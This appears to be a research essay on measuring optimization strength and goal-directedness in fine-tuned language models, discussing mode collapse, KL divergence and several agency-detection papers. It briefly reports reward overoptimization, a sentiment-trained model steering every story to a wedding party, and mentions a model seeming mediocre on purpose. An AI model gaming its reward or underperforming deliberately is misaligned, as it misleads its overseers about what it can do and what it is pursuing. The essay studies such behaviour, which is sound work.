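| Openings and layout (accuracy stays at 80% after the swap) | 33 |
| Choice of the next step (accuracy falls to 50% after the swap) | 12 |
| All other positions (no clear result) | 15 |

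The last three rows add up to the total of 60 nats. For this outcome, 33 nats are style, 12 are at least partly a means to correct answers, and 15 remain unexplained. The style prompt removes 30 nats, which roughly agrees with the 33 from the swap. The total already includes the 1.5 nats of outcome divergence, which are a better starting point than the 60 for estimating how strongly the policy selects for correct answers.

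Outcome divergence is hard to estimate when the base model rarely succeeds. If it fails all 32 attempts at a problem, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its chance of success is below about 9 per cent. For a policy that always solves the problem, that puts the outcome divergence at 2.4 nats or more, and the samples give no upper limit. The answer checker's scores can also reflect style as well as ability. In the AIME experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 12 per cent of the base model's responses had no final answer, so learning to finish in the required format would count as solving more problems.

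The style prompt can overstate the share of style, as it would have for the larger Llama 2 model. Swaps can understate it. If mixing two models lowers accuracy by itself, wording that doesn't affect the outcome will seem to contribute to it.

The effects of separate groups may also overlap. A model might need either a certain opening or a certain later phrase to start reasoning, so removing either one alone would do no harm, but removing both would. Because of such overlap, Zhang and colleagues warn against adding up the shares of the gain that different interventions recover. Researchers should also swap all the seemingly harmless groups at once, and count them as style only if the outcome still holds.

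The grouping should depend only on the text before each position. Grouping positions by the token the policy wrote would separate the tokens it favours from those it avoids, and the second group could have a negative total. The choice of positions to swap can also matter. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several criteria for choosing them at equal replacement rates, including the KL at a position and whether training made the chosen token more or less likely.

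Finally, a threshold can miss divergence made up of small differences at many positions. The forward swap test covers this case by letting the base model write at all of those positions together. Its results suggest that small differences contribute little to accuracy, however many nats they add to the total.

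## Is a model that always gives the same answer a strong optimizer?

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, ranked by quality, and the reference model gives each equally often. Policy A always gives the answer ranked 500th. Policy B always gives the best one. Policy C picks evenly among the ten best. The table compares the policies' entropy, KL divergence from the reference, and optimization strength (Yudkowsky's measure, with answers ordered by quality).

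| Policy | Entropy, nats | KL, nats | Strength, average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6.9 | 0 | 1.4 |
| A, always the 500th | 0 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| B, always the best | 0 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| C, evenly among the top ten | 2.3 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

A and B have the same entropy and the same KL from the reference, because each always gives an answer that the reference gives one time in 1,000. They differ only in how their answers rank. Half of the reference's answers are at least as good as A's, which amounts to 1 bit of optimization, while only one in 1,000 is at least as good as B's, which amounts to about 10 bits. C has more entropy than A and a smaller KL, but it is a far stronger optimizer.

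A diverges from the reference by 6.9 nats, yet by this measure it is a slightly weaker optimizer than the reference. The reference averages 1.4 bits because its random draws are occasionally very good.

Outcome divergence doesn't solve the problem here, because it measures how much the outcomes changed, not whether they improved. If the outcome is the answer's rank, all of A's 6.9 nats are outcome divergence, because A has completely changed which ranks occur. This limitation matters little when the only outcomes are right and wrong and accuracy has gone up, but with many possible outcomes we also need to know which are better than others.

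### Why collapse might be a sign of optimization

When one answer is best, any variety makes a model's answers worse on average, and C loses about 2.2 bits this way compared with B. Variety also hurts when a model is unsure of the facts. If it estimates that a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, the most useful reply is "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" once.

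So strong optimizers often look collapsed, but weak optimizers seem to collapse easily too. Repetitive training examples can cause collapse, as can an update rule that favours whichever answer is already most likely. If most models with such training would collapse whether or not they were strong optimizers, seeing collapse hardly changes the odds that a model is one.

*Predicting vs. Acting* makes a stronger argument about long responses. To carry out a plan, a model has to rely on its own later steps. If it opens a proof by announcing three cases, it must then deal with three cases, so it helps if its later behaviour is predictable in advance. The risks of random choices also add up. If each token had a 0.1 per cent chance of derailing the text, 39 per cent of 500-token responses would go wrong somewhere, and later tokens would build on the mistake. *Predicting vs. Acting* concludes that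 some loss of variety is probably inevitable in a successful agent, and not just a side effect of RLHF.

The researchers drew 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts from base and RLHF models. They sampled the base models more narrowly so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall. The RLHF models still repeated themselves much more across responses. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens (roughly, words) for a prompt appeared in 60 per cent of their responses, and about a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

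The researchers then aligned the responses with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same aligned position in at least a fifth of the responses. In the examples they plotted, the 70B Llama 2 chat model produced several such spans in a fixed order, with varied text between them, while the base model produced none. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and end of responses.

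The researchers interpret the spans as an implicit blueprint. A memorized template would look the same in the output, so they also examined the models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on that activity to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. It did better on the RLHF model than on the base model, which could mean that the RLHF model looks further ahead. But the base model's activity also predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's activity predicted the base model's text, so at least part of the effect comes from the RLHF model's text being easier to predict.

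The argument also doesn't explain why a model would repeat itself across responses. An agent that follows a plan needs to be predictable within a response once it has begun, but it doesn't need to choose the same plan every time. Suppose C's ten answers are each 500 tokens long and all start with different tokens. All 2.3 nats of its entropy then fall on the first token, which determines the other 499, so C can rely on its later steps as fully as A can. The paper does suggest a separate reason for repetition across responses. A model in training may return to passages that earned a high reward before because exploring is riskier. That is a reason to expect collapse during training, but it doesn't make the repeated passages the best ones available.

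Later experiments weaken the link between predictability and success. Yang and colleagues found that entropy falls over the course of a response, but this also happens in base models, so a model can become more certain as it writes without being trained to act. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a mixture of the base and trained models, which kept most of the gain in accuracy while producing more varied responses, so most of the benefit on those problems did not depend on losing variety.

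### A goal can be invented for any output

If A's goal is "give the answer ranked 500th", A is as strong an optimizer as B. Only one answer in 1,000 satisfies that goal, and A gives it every time, so A scores 10 bits. Any policy with a fixed output can score 10 bits if its goal is defined as giving that output.

This question is a version of an old objection to inferring goals from behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes expected utility perfectly if its utility is 1 for doing whatever it does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives Rohin Shah's reasoning. Every behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function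 cannot be enough to make a system goal-directed. The post accepts this as technically sound, but argues that Shah overlooks a connection between consistent choices and goals.

Besides stating the goal in advance, the remedy is to require that a claim about goals save more information in predicting behavior than it takes to state. By this standard, as Yudkowsky points out in *Measuring Optimization Power*, there is no need to say that a coin that always lands heads "wants" to do so.

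Someone who knows only the reference model needs about 1,000 bits to record 100 answers from A, at 10 bits each. The description "it always gives this answer" needs only 10 bits to specify the answer, and the rest can then be predicted without more bits. Adding that A wants to give this answer makes the description longer without predicting anything more.

On a single question, the same is true of B. The goal becomes a useful description of B's answers when the question changes. Suppose B answers 100 questions, each with its own 1,000 possible answers, and gives the best answer to every one. Listing its answers now takes about 1,000 bits, while "it gives the best answer" needs only a definition of quality. If someone has already stated that definition, describing the goal takes almost no additional bits.

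It would be strange if A's answers also ranked exactly 500th on all 100 questions. Something in the system would have to track quality closely to do that, perhaps to seem mediocre, and A would then have a goal worth attributing to it. An ordinary collapsed model gives a stock answer whose rank varies from question to question.

### Wedding parties and the number 97

Two cases of collapse in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus's post about text-davinci-002, look alike at first.

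The first is an anecdote that Paul Christiano passed on from his time at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. They tested it on openings from a collection of fiction, and every story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story it was given, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

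The other case is a bias towards certain numbers. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The fine-tuned text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Its most likely answer changed with the wording of the request but was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability that ranged from about 10 to 70 per cent. When the prompt described a roll of a fair die, the highest number was the most likely answer. The probabilities were closest to even when the prompt imitated a Python session.

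The developers chose positive sentiment as the reward in advance, and the sentiment model evidently scored weddings very highly. If only one base-model story in 10,000 would score as well (an invented figure), each story that ends in a wedding party represents about 13 bits of optimization for positive sentiment. If the goal were a good story instead, the same endings might represent very little optimization.

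Choosing 97 serves no such goal, because no single integer is better than another for someone who wants a random one. Every answer the base model might give is therefore at least as good as 97, and the strength is 0 bits. The divergence can still be considerable. If the reference were uniform over the 101 integers and a policy put 70 per cent on 97 and spread the rest evenly, its KL from the reference would be 2.6 nats. Over many requests, the model does worse than its base because it no longer gives an even spread of numbers to anyone who needs one.

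A goal of appearing random could explain why the model picks 97, which may look more random than 50 to a human rater, but it doesn't explain why the model would prefer the highest number on a die. The penalty for goals should discourage adding another one for each new prompt.

This settles which of the two outputs is strong, but the wedding stories could still be a habit left over from training. Training certainly selected for sentiment. To find out whether the trained model also selects for it, we have to change something and see how the model's output changes.

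### Changing which answer is good

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts an agent with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

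0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and the mouse has a chance to learn this. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese will start going left, while a mouse with a habit of going right will carry on and succeed only 30 per cent of the time.

The experimenters could instead leave the cheese where it is and make the ice more slippery, so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. The probabilities swap again. This version also detects a mouse that has only learned to head for where the cheese usually is, because the mouse now has to head away from the cheese to reach it.

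The test is a useful check on the 10 bits for policy B. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France gives the best possible answer every time, but it needs only a stored fact to do so. Suppose the user explains that the government has moved to Lyon in the novel they are writing, then asks for the capital in the novel. A model that still says "Paris" was repeating an answer that happened to be good. To test A, B and C the same way, we could add a requirement that reorders the 1,000 answers, then see whether each policy switches to the new top answer.

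Kenton and colleagues doubt that trained policies will generally pass the test. Most reinforcement learning policies have fixed weights once training ends, so they would behave differently only after retraining in a changed environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They treat a thermostat the same way, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known.

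Language models are harder to test than thermostats because they can adapt without any change in their weights when the prompt describes a new situation. A fair test has to include that description and use changes that training didn't cover. A model that adapts to one announced change may have learned that particular response. If it keeps finding the best answer under many unfamiliar changes, explaining its behavior as a list of habits requires a longer and longer list, which makes that explanation less plausible.

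### Blocking the usual route

The other kind of test keeps the goal fixed and disturbs the system while it pursues that goal. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses this idea to define an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with a different number while the program is running, it will still arrive at the same result, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

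The definition makes optimization a matter of degree. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom even if someone pushes it, but a barrier across the slope stops it, so it counts as a weak optimizing system. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, and the ball and robot together withstand many more kinds of disturbance.

Janus tested text-davinci-002 with disturbances of this sort. The model's most likely answer to a variant of "Are bugs real?" ended by leaving it to the individual to decide. Janus changed a few words partway through and let the model continue, and it came back to almost the same ending. A larger edit added that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, and the final sentence then matched the original word for word. The model concluded that bugs were probably real only after further edits. Janus did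 not find similar behaviour in the base model, even at low temperature, and remarked that the fine-tuned model resembled "a coherent goal-directed agent" more than a simulator, without claiming to know what this meant.

By Flint's definition this is a kind of optimization, with the stock ending as the target. Policy A would qualify too if it returned to its 500th-ranked answer after someone edited the first half, because the definition doesn't depend on the answer's quality. But these models seem closer to the ball than to the robot. A stock ending can follow many different beginnings, and a model that gives it high probability after all of them will return to it without comparing it to anything.

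A more revealing test would block the model's usual output but leave it other ways to reach the same result. For the wedding model, software could set the probability of words such as "wedding" and "bride" to zero. If the stories then ended with births and reunions that scored nearly as well, the model would have reached the same result in a different way. If they drifted off or tried to describe a wedding in other words, the model's target was the wedding itself. Blocking 97 would just produce another number, because that answer had no further result to preserve.

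This test can mislead as well. Training may have reinforced births and reunions too, only less strongly than weddings, and removing the wedding habit would expose the weaker ones. The section break is suggestive because it looks like a way to reach a wedding when the story offers no easy path to one. Janus predicted that the model would use such breaks more often when the opening left no short, plausible transition. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into it, so the only evidence is one remembered instance.

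Flint also asks whether a small change can give a system a new target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but no comparably small change would do that for a ball rolling on its own. In a language model, adding a sentence to the prompt is a small change. If B gives the shortest adequate answer when asked for it, and the funniest when asked for that, it has something like the robot's flexibility. A doesn't, because it gives the 500th answer whatever the prompt asks for.

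### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried to turn such judgements into numbers by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. One is that the system is a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. The other is that it is an agent, which mostly takes the actions that best serve some goal. They start with even odds, work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each explanation, and apply Bayes' rule.

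One experiment compared device and agent explanations for the movements of a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent had one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 100 million to one. They also favoured it when the triangle followed the walls. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one. The agent explanation was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, so a system can count as an agent even if it pursues its goal inefficiently.

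Running in circles is probably the closest analogue to policy A, and a simplified calculation for A gives the same result. Suppose the devices are 1,000 equally likely rules of the form "always give this answer", and the only agent always gives the best answer. However many times A repeats its answer, its record has a probability of one in 1,000 under the devices taken together and zero under the agent, so A is classified as a device. B's record also has a probability of one in 1,000 under the devices, but it is certain under the agent, so B is classified as an agent by 1,000 to one.

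If we allow 1,000 equally likely agents, one for each answer a system might want to give, the agent and device hypotheses predict both records equally well, so the odds return to even for both A and B. Allowing invented goals therefore makes the method useless for telling agents from devices. It doesn't show that A is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues object that the method uses only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The simplified calculation has this flaw, since it would classify the model that always outputs "Paris" as an agent.

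### How much of the divergence a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts a policy. The method starts with an assumed utility function. For each level of success a policy could have, it finds the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and that level of success. It then selects the one that best predicts the real policy. The measure is the average gain in log-probability over a guess that all actions are equally likely.

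In the paper's simplest example, a mouse chooses between two directions and can tell where the cheese is. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its goal-directedness is 0.19 nats. If it always goes towards the cheese, its goal-directedness is log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The measure has a close connection with KL divergence. For a single choice, its definition rearranges to

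goal-directedness = KL(policy ‖ uniform choice) − KL(policy ‖ best goal-based prediction).

It is the part of the policy's divergence from random choice that the goal accounts for. In the example with 1,000 answers, the reference is uniform, so we can split each policy's KL from the reference in the same way. In the table, we assume that utility falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking.

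| Policy | KL, nats | Part that the goal of quality predicts | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| B | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| C | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

A's answers are of average quality, and the most random way to get average quality is to choose at random, so the goal predicts almost nothing about A. C has a small remainder because it is equally likely to give any of the top ten answers, while the goal-based prediction slightly favours the best of the ten and gives some probability to answers outside them.

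The measure has no sign, so a policy that always gave the worst answer would score 6.9 nats, like B. Its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can count worse-than-random performance as negative. Yudkowsky's measure gives the always-worst policy 0 bits.

They also address invented goals. If the utility function can be anything and can depend on the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy reaches the maximum score, so A would score 6.9 nats for the goal of giving its own answer. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. They instead define goals over something that the actions affect. For a model that writes code, this might be whether the program runs.

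One of their experiments shows how a narrow habit can be mistaken for a narrow goal. An agent on a grid had to reach any one of several target squares. The researchers added more targets, which made the task easier and so lowered the agent's measured goal-directedness towards the real reward. When they let the method search for the best-fitting utility function instead, measured goal-directedness stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest targets and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular. A model that always gives the same one of many correct answers would look the same. It might seem to be pursuing that exact wording, when the task required only a correct answer and training happened to settle on this one.

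### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods can be objective. One problem they raise is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, B's record on one question fits "give the best answer", "give one of the top ten" and "give exactly this text". They also imagine a maze with no cheese, where every strategy is equally good at finding cheese and a searching mouse can't be distinguished from one wandering at random. A mouse in this maze scores zero whether or not it wants cheese. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

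This objection seems right about the general question of whether a system has goals. It is weaker when someone has named a goal and asks whether a particular policy serves it. Given the ranking, A and B differ in quality whether or not we think either of them wants anything. We can also narrow down B's goal by changing the question so that its old text is no longer the best answer, because B would then repeat the text if its goal were "exactly this text" and change it if its goal were "the best answer".

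A policy can also do badly at a goal because it lacks the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Everitt and others for separating ability from goal pursuit. It involves measuring what a system is capable of in controlled tasks, working out the best it could do with those capabilities, and comparing this with what it does. Applied to A, this would mean showing it the 1,000 answers and asking it to rank them. If it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, its single bit of strength is little evidence of whether it is trying. If it ranks them accurately but still gives the 500th, it could choose a better answer and isn't using that ability for the goal.
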